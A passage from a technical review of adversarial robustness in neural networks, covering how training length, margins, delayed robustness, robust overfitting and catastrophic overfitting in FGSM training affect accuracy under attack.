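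### How quickly training can replace the initial direction

In other networks, the influence of the initial weights can fade within a few training steps. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks from independent random weights, using different batches of images. After every step, BenShmuel computed an adversarial direction for each network on the same test images and measured the angle between the two. This angle is close to 90° for unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. The smallest angle among 100,000 pairs of random vectors was 85.29°.

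One pair of fully connected networks learned to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Before training, the average angle over more than 100 test images was almost 90°. After one step on a batch of 128 images, it was below 40°, though both networks were still only 50% accurate. One network's accuracy began to improve at step 3 and the other's at step 10. BenShmuel found the same effect in convolutional networks and in a larger network that learned to distinguish goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

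If each adversarial direction consists of a shared part and an independent random part, an angle of 40° means that the shared part makes up about 77% of the direction's squared length. The two networks' initial weights have nothing in common, so the shared part must come from training. So even after one training step, an attack on these networks mostly exploited something that training had introduced.

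BenShmuel traces the alignment to the first layer. The average angle between the updates to different hidden units was about 73° to 76°, both within a network and between networks, compared with about 89° for random vectors. Each update is a weighted sum of images, so similarities between the images could explain this. The input gradient combines the weights of many hidden units, so a direction they share can build up while their random differences partly cancel.

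The speed of the change depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most of the experiments used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. BenShmuel found a weaker effect with this optimiser unless the learning rate was high.

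This also helps to explain the contrast with lazy training. The cat and dog experiment used a learning rate of 0.01. If a hidden unit's 3,072 initial weights have a variance of 1/3,072, the weight vector has a length of about 1, and the first Adam step moves it by about 0.55. In the lazy MNIST networks with 100,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, a unit's initial weight vector had a length of about 28 and could move by at most 0.03 during all of training. The number of steps is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the initial network remains.

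BenShmuel's results don't show that the networks became more robust, because the angle between two adversarial directions doesn't measure how large a perturbation must be to change a prediction. A network can lose its random adversarial direction within one training step and acquire a learned one that is just as easy to exploit.

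## Training much longer: when robustness appears late

After a network has fitted every training example, its decision boundary can keep moving. If the boundary moves away from the data, the network becomes harder to attack, contrary to the hypothesis. A theorem describes this movement for linear classifiers. In some deep networks, researchers have measured robust accuracy rising long after clean accuracy levelled off, an effect called delayed robustness.

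### How the boundary moves after every answer is right

A training set is linearly separable if some linear classifier classifies every example correctly. The margin of such a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss with a small enough step size gradually turns the weights towards the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, whatever the starting weights.

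This happens because an example's contribution to the weight updates is roughly e^(−score) once its score is large. The examples with the lowest scores therefore dominate the updates, and the weights shift in a direction that raises those scores.

Two training points are enough to show this. Let x be an input multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so that a classifier with weights w is right whenever w·x is positive. Suppose the two values of x are (4, 0) and (0, 1). One gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to (4, 1), which leave the point (0, 1) only 1/√17, or 0.24, from the boundary. Weights proportional to (1, 4) give the largest possible margin, with both points 4/√17, or 0.97, from the boundary.

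Under gradient flow, the second weight satisfies w₂ + e^(w₂) = t + 1, as in the earlier one-weight example, and the first satisfies 4w₁ + e^(4w₁) = 16t + 1.

| Time t | Decision distance of (0, 1) | Decision distance of (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| after one step | 0.24 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| limit | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model classifies both points correctly from the first step, so clean accuracy on them never changes. But robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of 0.5 rises from 50% to 100% as training continues, so stopping after one step would be a mistake.

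The late gains are tiny, though. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, while the smallest distance rises only from 0.94 to 0.96. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives 1/log t as the general rate at which the gap to the largest margin shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training in this setting as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

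Soudry and colleagues also show that the validation loss can rise while the direction of the weights is still improving. A few misclassified validation examples are enough to cause this, because their loss grows with the size of the weights. Someone who stops training when the validation loss starts to rise would therefore stop too soon.

Long training also reduces the influence of the initial weights. Suppose the example has a third feature that is zero in both training inputs, with an initial weight of 1. Training never changes that weight. At t = 10, the weight lowers the smallest distance from 0.87 to 0.80. By t = 1,000, the other weights have grown so much that it lowers the distance by only about 0.01.

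The theorem guarantees only that the smallest distance will be larger. In the table, the distance for (4, 0) shrinks by more than half while the distance for (0, 1) grows, and the average falls from 2.06 to 0.97. An attacker with a budget of 1 can change one of the two answers at every stage shown, and both in the limit. The benefit can also be negligible, as in the earlier example with 1,000 weak features, where long training barely raised robust accuracy.

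### Why a larger margin may not protect a network

Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, extended the margin result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss turns the weights θ towards a stationary point of this problem:

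minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here N(x) is the network's output and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be a minimum.

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. Those weights also give the largest decision distance for a linear classifier, but they may not for a network with a hidden layer.

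Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d orthogonal training inputs of length √d, half labelled +1 and half −1. They compare two ReLU networks that each have one hidden unit per example and give every example a score of exactly 1 in favour of its label.

In one network, each hidden unit has a bias of −1, which keeps it switched off unless the input is close to its own example. No perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes an answer. The other network has no biases and its input weights are half as large, so it does better on the minimisation problem. But every example is exactly at the threshold where all the other hidden units switch on. An attacker can slightly switch on all the units of the opposite class, and their small contributions add up, so a perturbation of length 2√2 (about 2.83) reverses the output from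 +1 to −1.

When inputs have 3,072 values, as CIFAR-10 images do, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7, while the other network can fail under a perturbation of length 2.83, about 5% of the input's length.

Their theorem covers every stationary point of the problem for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. If the m training examples are nearly orthogonal and neither class is rare, a single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the network's answer on every example. Its length is √(d/m), up to a constant factor. They also prove that robust networks exist for the same data.

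For random inputs with 3,072 values, the condition on the data allows fewer than about ten training examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments on larger sets of random inputs with random labels, with up to about 31,600 examples in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the lowest score, and perturbations along a single direction, with length well below √d, changed the answers for all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference.

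These results weaken the case for very long training, but they do not support early stopping either, because they describe the limit of training without comparing it with earlier checkpoints. For orthogonal inputs, a linear classifier after one training step from zero has a decision distance of exactly √(d/m), which is already as small as the theorem's perturbation, up to a constant. The limit is also hard to reach in practice. Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate to get the loss below 10⁻³⁰.

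### Robust accuracy that rises after clean accuracy has levelled off

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) makes the strongest experimental case against stopping early. "Grokking" is a sudden improvement in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training set. Earlier research had found it mainly in small arithmetic tasks and in networks with unusually large initial weights. Humayun and colleagues instead looked for a late improvement in accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images, which they measured throughout training.

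In one experiment, a ResNet18 without batch normalisation was trained on CIFAR-10 using standard training and no weight decay. Its accuracy under PGD attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps, when clean accuracy had already levelled off, and almost equalled clean accuracy by 200,000 steps. Experiments with this kind of network used batch sizes from 64 to 512 images, so 10,000 steps could be anywhere from about 13 to 102 epochs, and 200,000 steps from about 256 to 2,048.

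The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and in a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. In the MNIST network, the rise began after about 2,000 epochs.

If these measurements are sound, they contradict the testable form of the hypothesis for these networks. Robust accuracy R(t) peaks after clean accuracy C(t) does, and the accuracy drop C − R shrinks late in training. Stopping as soon as clean accuracy levels off therefore loses most of the robustness the network would have gained.

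Humayun and colleagues report that higher-capacity networks, whether wider or deeper, became robust sooner, as did networks with more training data. The more randomly labelled examples an MNIST network had to memorise, the later the changes that accompany robustness appeared in the network.

### Local complexity

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness through the geometry of ReLU networks. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a boundary in the input space. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one. They measure local complexity, the number of boundaries that pass close to a given input.

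To calculate it, they choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other and move the input 0.005 each way along each one, which gives 50 nearby points. They pass these points through the network one layer at a time and count the hidden units that are on for some points and off for others.

During training, local complexity typically falls, then rises until the network has fitted its training set, and then falls again. During the second fall, the boundaries between linear regions move away from the data and collect near the decision boundary. Robust accuracy rises after this fall begins. In one network, two-dimensional slices of the input space near the decision boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 linear regions, while slices of equal area elsewhere contained 33,000 and 32,000.

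Low local complexity does not by itself make a network robust. A linear classifier has zero local complexity everywhere and can still be fragile, and so can random networks that are almost linear around each input. Within a linear region, the distance at which two scores become equal is the gap between them divided by the length of the gap's gradient. Removing nearby boundaries between linear regions does not directly change the gap or the length of its gradient.

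The measure also covers a much smaller neighbourhood than the attack does. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.66, more than 300 times the measure's distance of 0.005. Local complexity may therefore be a useful sign that a network is reorganising, but it doesn't explain why the reorganised network should resist an attack.

Batch normalisation largely removes delayed robustness. For each hidden unit, it subtracts the input's average over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The subtraction places the unit's boundary through the middle of the data, where its average squared distance from the examples is smallest. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to a convolutional network that had shown delayed robustness, the late rise in robustness disappeared. A ResNet18 with batch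 normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet collection, showed no second fall in local complexity.

The geometric explanation is incomplete, because batch normalisation's learned shift could move the boundaries away from the data again. The experimental result matters more, because many image classifiers, including the usual ResNets, use batch normalisation. There is little reason to expect that training those networks longer will produce a late gain in robustness.

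### Why PGD can fail on a confident network

A late rise in accuracy under PGD could also come from a weaker attack. Humayun and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for a very long time without weight decay, which tends to make their scores grow without limit.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, describe a rounding problem they call Softmax Collapse, which large scores can cause in the cross-entropy loss. The loss compares the exponential of the correct score with the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If the correct score is far enough ahead of the others, the sum rounds to the exponential of the correct score alone. In 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, this happens at a lead of about 17. The loss and its gradient with respect to the correct score are then exactly zero.

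Collapse weakens PGD at first and later stops it. Following the exact input gradient raises the loss in two ways, by lowering the correct score and by raising the others. After collapse only the second remains, so PGD pushes the input in a distorted direction. The remaining gradient is very small, but its size doesn't matter at first because PGD uses only its sign. When the lead reaches about 90 to 100, the remaining terms also round to zero and PGD fails completely, as in the two-pixel example.

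Prieto and colleagues also found that, after a network had fitted its training set, most of each update scaled up the scores. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the pure scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Eventually the network stopped learning. In their arithmetic tasks, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit precision than with 32-bit. The same rounding can therefore end the slow growth of the margin and make the network look more robust than it is.

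*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.03 to 0.20 but doesn't state how it scaled the pixel values, so the strength of its attacks is also uncertain. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is close to 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10. If they were divided by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25, the same budget is only about 2/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

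Outside MNIST, PGD took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156. Without a random start, it could not reach the edge of the two largest budgets, 0.16 and 0.20. Robust accuracy also nearly equaled clean accuracy, which adversarial training does not usually achieve on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This suggests that the effective budget was small, the attack was weak, or both.

### What survives AutoAttack

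Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the measurements with AutoAttack. Two of its components address the problem of confident networks. One replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't change when all the scores grow in proportion, and the other, the Square attack, uses no gradients. Humayun and colleagues had also reported a late rise in robustness under AutoAttack in one experiment, but used PGD for the rest.

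Fahradyan and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack rose late in training in all their image networks, as well as in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare's text. They used these budgets:

| Network | Data | Budget | Gradient-free attack included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with residual connections | MNIST | 0.03 | yes |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | yes |
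| ViT Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | yes |
| ViT Small | Imagenette | 0.0025 | yes |
| GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01 | no |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile | 0.001 | no |

The two ViTs are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Their layer normalisation, which rescales each representation separately instead of using batch averages, didn't prevent late robustness, so the effect can occur in some widely used architectures.

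These results make it unlikely that the late rise comes entirely from gradient masking. The MNIST network, trained on squared error, provides further evidence. Squared error doesn't push a network's scores to grow without limit, so Softmax Collapse can't explain this network's late gain.

But the budgets for photographs are tiny. Neither this paper nor that of Humayun and colleagues states how the inputs were scaled. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, 0.0025 is less than two thirds of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and about a twelfth of 8/255. On MNIST, 0.03 is about an eighth of the budget that Sanyal and colleagues used in their experiment with two digit images. The attack was also lighter than AutoAttack's default, with 10 steps instead of 100 for the gradient-based components and 2,000 queries instead of 5,000 for the Square attack. The evidence that clean and robust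 accuracy nearly match at larger budgets still comes from PGD.

Prieto and colleagues connect delayed robustness to Lyu and Li's theorem that long training increases the margin. The theorem requires a loss such as the logistic, which keeps falling as the correct class's score rises, so it can't explain the result for the MNIST network, which was trained with squared error. Vardi and colleagues also showed that, even where the theorem applies, a larger margin in terms of the weights can go with a smaller decision distance.

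### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose another mechanism, which involves massive activations. These are a handful of values in the hidden representation, often seen in large language models, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The researchers found them in image networks too, where the activations grew as local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose.

A large value in a representation can move it away from the boundaries where hidden units switch on or off. Suppose a unit has weights (0.1, 1) and no bias. The representation (5, −0.5) lies exactly on its boundary, since 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the first value grows to 5,000, the unit's input becomes 499.5 and the distance to the boundary is about 497, so a small change to the second value can no longer switch the unit off.

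They prove a version of this for fully connected networks with residual connections. If one value is large enough at every layer, and every unit's weight on it is large enough, no perturbation within a chosen distance switches any unit on or off, so the network is exactly linear within that distance. As with local complexity, the theorem does not limit how steep the linear function is, so it does not guarantee a larger decision distance. It also does not cover attention or layer normalisation, although most of the networks in the experiments use both.

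One experiment tested for cause and effect by setting the largest activations in trained networks to zero and comparing this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. It measured consistency, the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether or not they are correct.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
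| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

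The rise in local complexity clearly shows that removing the massive activations brings the boundaries back towards the data. The fall in consistency is harder to interpret because the GPT also lost more than half its clean accuracy, and a damaged network's remaining predictions may have smaller margins, which makes them easier to overturn. Zeroing random activations is a weak comparison because they are small and removing them barely affects the network. A fairer comparison would damage the network by the same amount without changing the massive activations.

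### Language models during pretraining

The Pythia language models have public checkpoints from throughout their pretraining on The Pile, a large text collection, so Fahradyan and colleagues could track robustness during training without training the models themselves. In Pythia 1.4B (1.4 billion weights), accuracy under attack rose as the massive activations appeared and local complexity fell. Other sizes showed the same trend.

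The attack changed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. Someone who can only type text cannot make such small changes, because replacing a word changes its embedding by a large amount. The budget of 0.001 is hard to compare with pixel budgets because embeddings have their own scale. The smaller model's robustness was low in absolute terms, as the attack changed more than 93% of the intact Pythia 160M's predictions.

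The rise came relatively early in pretraining, whereas in the smaller experiments it came long after clean accuracy had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the much larger training set makes the rise come sooner, as more data did in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. If so, stopping early would reduce both accuracy and robustness, and there would be no long delay before robustness improved.

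### How widespread the effect is

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is mostly a curiosity of small arithmetic datasets and inflated initial weights, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed. Their criticism concerns delayed gains in clean accuracy, so it applies less directly to delayed robustness, which Humayun and colleagues found on ordinary image datasets with standard initial weights.

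Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that robustness can keep improving after validation accuracy has levelled off, citing Prieto and colleagues. However, Prieto and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks in their main experiments and cite Humayun and colleagues for the finding, so the citation doesn't add an independent replication.

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, provide some separate evidence of late robustness to random noise. They added Gaussian noise to training inputs and measured how far the outputs moved. On MNIST and on an arithmetic task, the outputs moved less and less after training accuracy had reached 100%. The weights were shrinking at the time, so smaller outputs may account for part of this. Random noise is also much easier to withstand than an attack.

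Longer training does not always make networks more robust, even to attacks with very small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images became more vulnerable late in training at a budget of 0.0008. On citation graphs, accuracy under attack peaked partway through training. Fahradyan and colleagues found that networks trained on images became more robust late in training at a budget of 0.0025. The two image experiments also differed in architecture, image size and length of training, so budget alone is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

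## Early stopping inside adversarial training

The best-known evidence for early stopping comes from adversarial training, where it works for a different reason than the one proposed for standard training. The loss in standard training doesn't include perturbed inputs, and the hypothesis is that long training makes the network sensitive to them as a side effect. In adversarial training, the network trains on perturbed inputs and keeps getting more robust on its training images throughout training, but past a certain point its robust accuracy on new images falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Stopping early preserves robustness that the network has already learned.

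### How much robustness late training destroys

Rice, Wong and Kolter measured the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They used a ResNet50 for ImageNet, a 28-layer Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18s for everything else. They attacked with PGD, using ten steps on every dataset except ImageNet. In the table, robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, "best" is the lowest test-set value at any epoch, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

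| Data | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
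| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

With the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, stopping early cut robust error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With the ℓ∞ budget, it cut robust error by 8.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, clean accuracy was still slightly higher at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint, so robustness peaked before clean accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts for standard training.

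The ImageNet gaps are the largest but the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released, and the error curves were very noisy. Clean error also rose by 13.5 and 23.1 points, so these networks were getting worse in general. The paper also gives three different values for the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet: 76/255, 128/255 and 3.

Picking the best checkpoint on the test set makes early stopping look better than it is. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a ResNet18 checkpoint. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set, so the bias was negligible.

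Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, achieved its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at an early checkpoint. Researchers generally regarded this result as a substantial advance, but the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack, so TRADES's apparent advantage had come from stopping early.

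### The role of the learning rate

In the CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error dropped sharply just after the first cut, then rose for most of the remaining training. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust error began to rise before any cut, and under ℓ2 attacks it was already rising after epoch 9. The low learning rate may therefore matter more than the cut, possibly because small steps let a network fit the peculiarities of individual examples, while larger steps would keep disrupting that fit.

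Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the learning rate gradually. Robust overfitting still occurred, and the best checkpoint was always worse than the best one from the schedule with the abrupt cut.

A short enough schedule can avoid the decline in robust accuracy. With single-step adversarial training, a 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell to zero ended with a robust error of 53.2%, compared with 53.7% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Shorter runs underperformed, and longer ones overfitted. Choosing the length of such a schedule is therefore a way of stopping early without monitoring robust accuracy during the run.

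### Other regularisers and larger networks

Rice and colleagues then tested whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and tuned each remedy separately. The ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and the ℓ2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier.

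| Method | Robust error, final | Robust error, best checkpoint | Clean error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 19.0% |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1% | 40.2% | 17.2% |

The "final" value for early stopping is from the checkpoint chosen on the held-out images. None of the penalties, cutout or mixup matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Cutout came closest, about two points worse. (An appendix lists 51.4% instead of 55.2% for the ℓ2 penalty, which is still worse than early stopping.) Strong ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but they left robust error high on both.

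The "best checkpoint" columns show each method's results when combined with early stopping. Mixup and the ℓ2 penalty improved robust error by less than half a point, which could easily be chance. The ℓ2 penalty improved clean error more clearly, from 18.2% to 14.9%, at nearly the same robust error.

Only the extra images improved robust error substantially. Even with them, the choice of checkpoint mattered, because robust test error kept fluctuating over a range of almost ten points after training had converged. The 40.2% may therefore be slightly optimistic.

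Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Robust error rose from its best to its final value by 7 points in the wider network and 8.2 in the narrower one, so extra capacity did not make long training more harmful within this range. The narrower network was more robust when stopped early than the wider one was when trained to the end.

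### Proposed causes

One explanation is that the training sets are too small. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) emphasises statistical error, the mismatch between a finite training set and the population it represents. It notes that training a network to withstand every data distribution close to the training set also leads to robust overfitting, unless the method allows for statistical error. The benefit of the semi-supervised images fits this explanation. But a shortage of data doesn't by itself explain why a network loses robustness it had already achieved with the same data.

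Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, investigated which examples do the damage. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a training run. The easiest images were typical members of their class, while the hardest were unusual, ambiguous or even wrongly labelled. They then trained ResNet18s for 200 epochs on 10,000 images at a time, using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

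- On randomly chosen images, robust test error rose late in training, as usual.
- On the easiest images, there was no late rise.
- On the hardest images, the networks never did much better than guessing on perturbed test images, even with longer training or a different optimiser.

Networks trained on the hardest images without perturbations still learned something useful. These images therefore seem most harmful when the network must also fit perturbed versions of them.

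The earlier example of two images a distance of 5 apart, whose outputs must differ by 10, helps to explain why. Suppose the network must also give each image's output to every input within a distance of 1 of that image. The output must then change by 10 over a distance of 3, so the slope must reach at least 3.3 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues prove a related lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of a network that fits its perturbed training examples well. This limit grows with the budget and with the difficulty of the examples.

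This is strong evidence that hard examples contribute to robust overfitting. However, Liu and colleagues found that removing them was not the best remedy, presumably because the network learns about rare but genuine members of a class from some of them. They report that successful remedies adapt either the perturbed inputs or the target labels so that the network does not fit the hard examples too closely.

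Other researchers blame label noise more directly. In standard training, wrong labels create small regions where the network misclassifies inputs. The two explanations overlap because the hardest images in adversarial training include wrongly labelled ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists label noise among the existing explanations and proposes another, based on how networks use the features of different classes.

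The same paper compares ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting is severe at the larger budgets and much milder at 2/255. Standard training is adversarial training with a budget of zero, but this trend doesn't predict how a standard network's accuracy under an attack of 8/255 changes during training. The experiments use the same budget for training and testing, so at a budget of zero the test measures only clean accuracy.

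Another explanation for robust overfitting is a sharp loss landscape, which *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names as a key factor alongside the memorisation of non-robust examples. Methods that favour flatter solutions, such as perturbing the weights during training, have also reduced robust overfitting. Their success is only indirect evidence that sharpness is a cause, because they may also make hard examples more difficult to memorise.

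*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes several kinds of overfitting to over-memorisation, in which a network suddenly becomes very confident about particular training patterns. Its method for discouraging this reduces overfitting in standard training and in both multi-step and single-step adversarial training. That doesn't prove the overfitting has the same cause in all three, and the collapse in single-step training differs from robust overfitting in several ways.

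### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Running PGD on every training batch makes adversarial training about ten times as expensive as standard training. Single-step adversarial training is cheaper because it perturbs each input only once, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Adversarial training with FGSM can work well for many epochs before the network loses nearly all its robustness within one, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports this failure in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy under FGSM would therefore have selected a network with no real robustness.

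The collapse happens because FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations. Its single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the direction of the input gradient at each image with its direction at a random point nearby. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, which made the gradient at the image almost useless for predicting the loss elsewhere within the budget.

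This collapse doesn't require high capacity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise. When they set this filter to zero, the similarity between nearby gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting appears only on new images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also separated the two experimentally by adding a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps nearby input gradients aligned. Single-step training then ran for 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting, but training for more than 30 epochs still made test robustness slightly worse.

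Stopping just before the collapse avoids it, but the network ends up less robust than it would with better training. With a budget of 8/255, early-stopped FGSM training reached 36.4% robust accuracy. Still with early stopping, reducing the training step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised this to 45.4%. Training with ten-step PGD reached 50.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that early stopping often greatly reduces clean accuracy as well, because the collapse can come before the network has learned enough.

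Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also saved a running average of the weights that gave recent weights more influence. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

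Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones. After the collapse, this destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the whole path. Reversing the change would therefore barely affect the training loss, so training for longer would be unlikely to restore the lost robustness.

This suggests an alternative to stopping. Whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply, Pan replaces the current weights with their average and continues training. On CIFAR-10, Pan's training method collapsed in half the runs without these resets and in none with them. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% over four runs. But resetting did not work for plain FGSM training. Pan's method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, which helps keep the average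 robust.

Ordinary weight penalties don't reliably prevent the collapse either. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), networks trained with an ℓ2 penalty still lost their robustness late in training. Limiting the size of the weights helped somewhat, but training was unstable and the collapse could return.

### When adversarial training has too few examples

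Even with early stopping, adversarial training can produce less robust networks than standard training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using only 20 photographs. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They trained one set of networks on perturbed photographs and another on unaltered ones, and stopped both at the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out data. Early stopping narrowed the gap between the two sets, but robust error still averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training.

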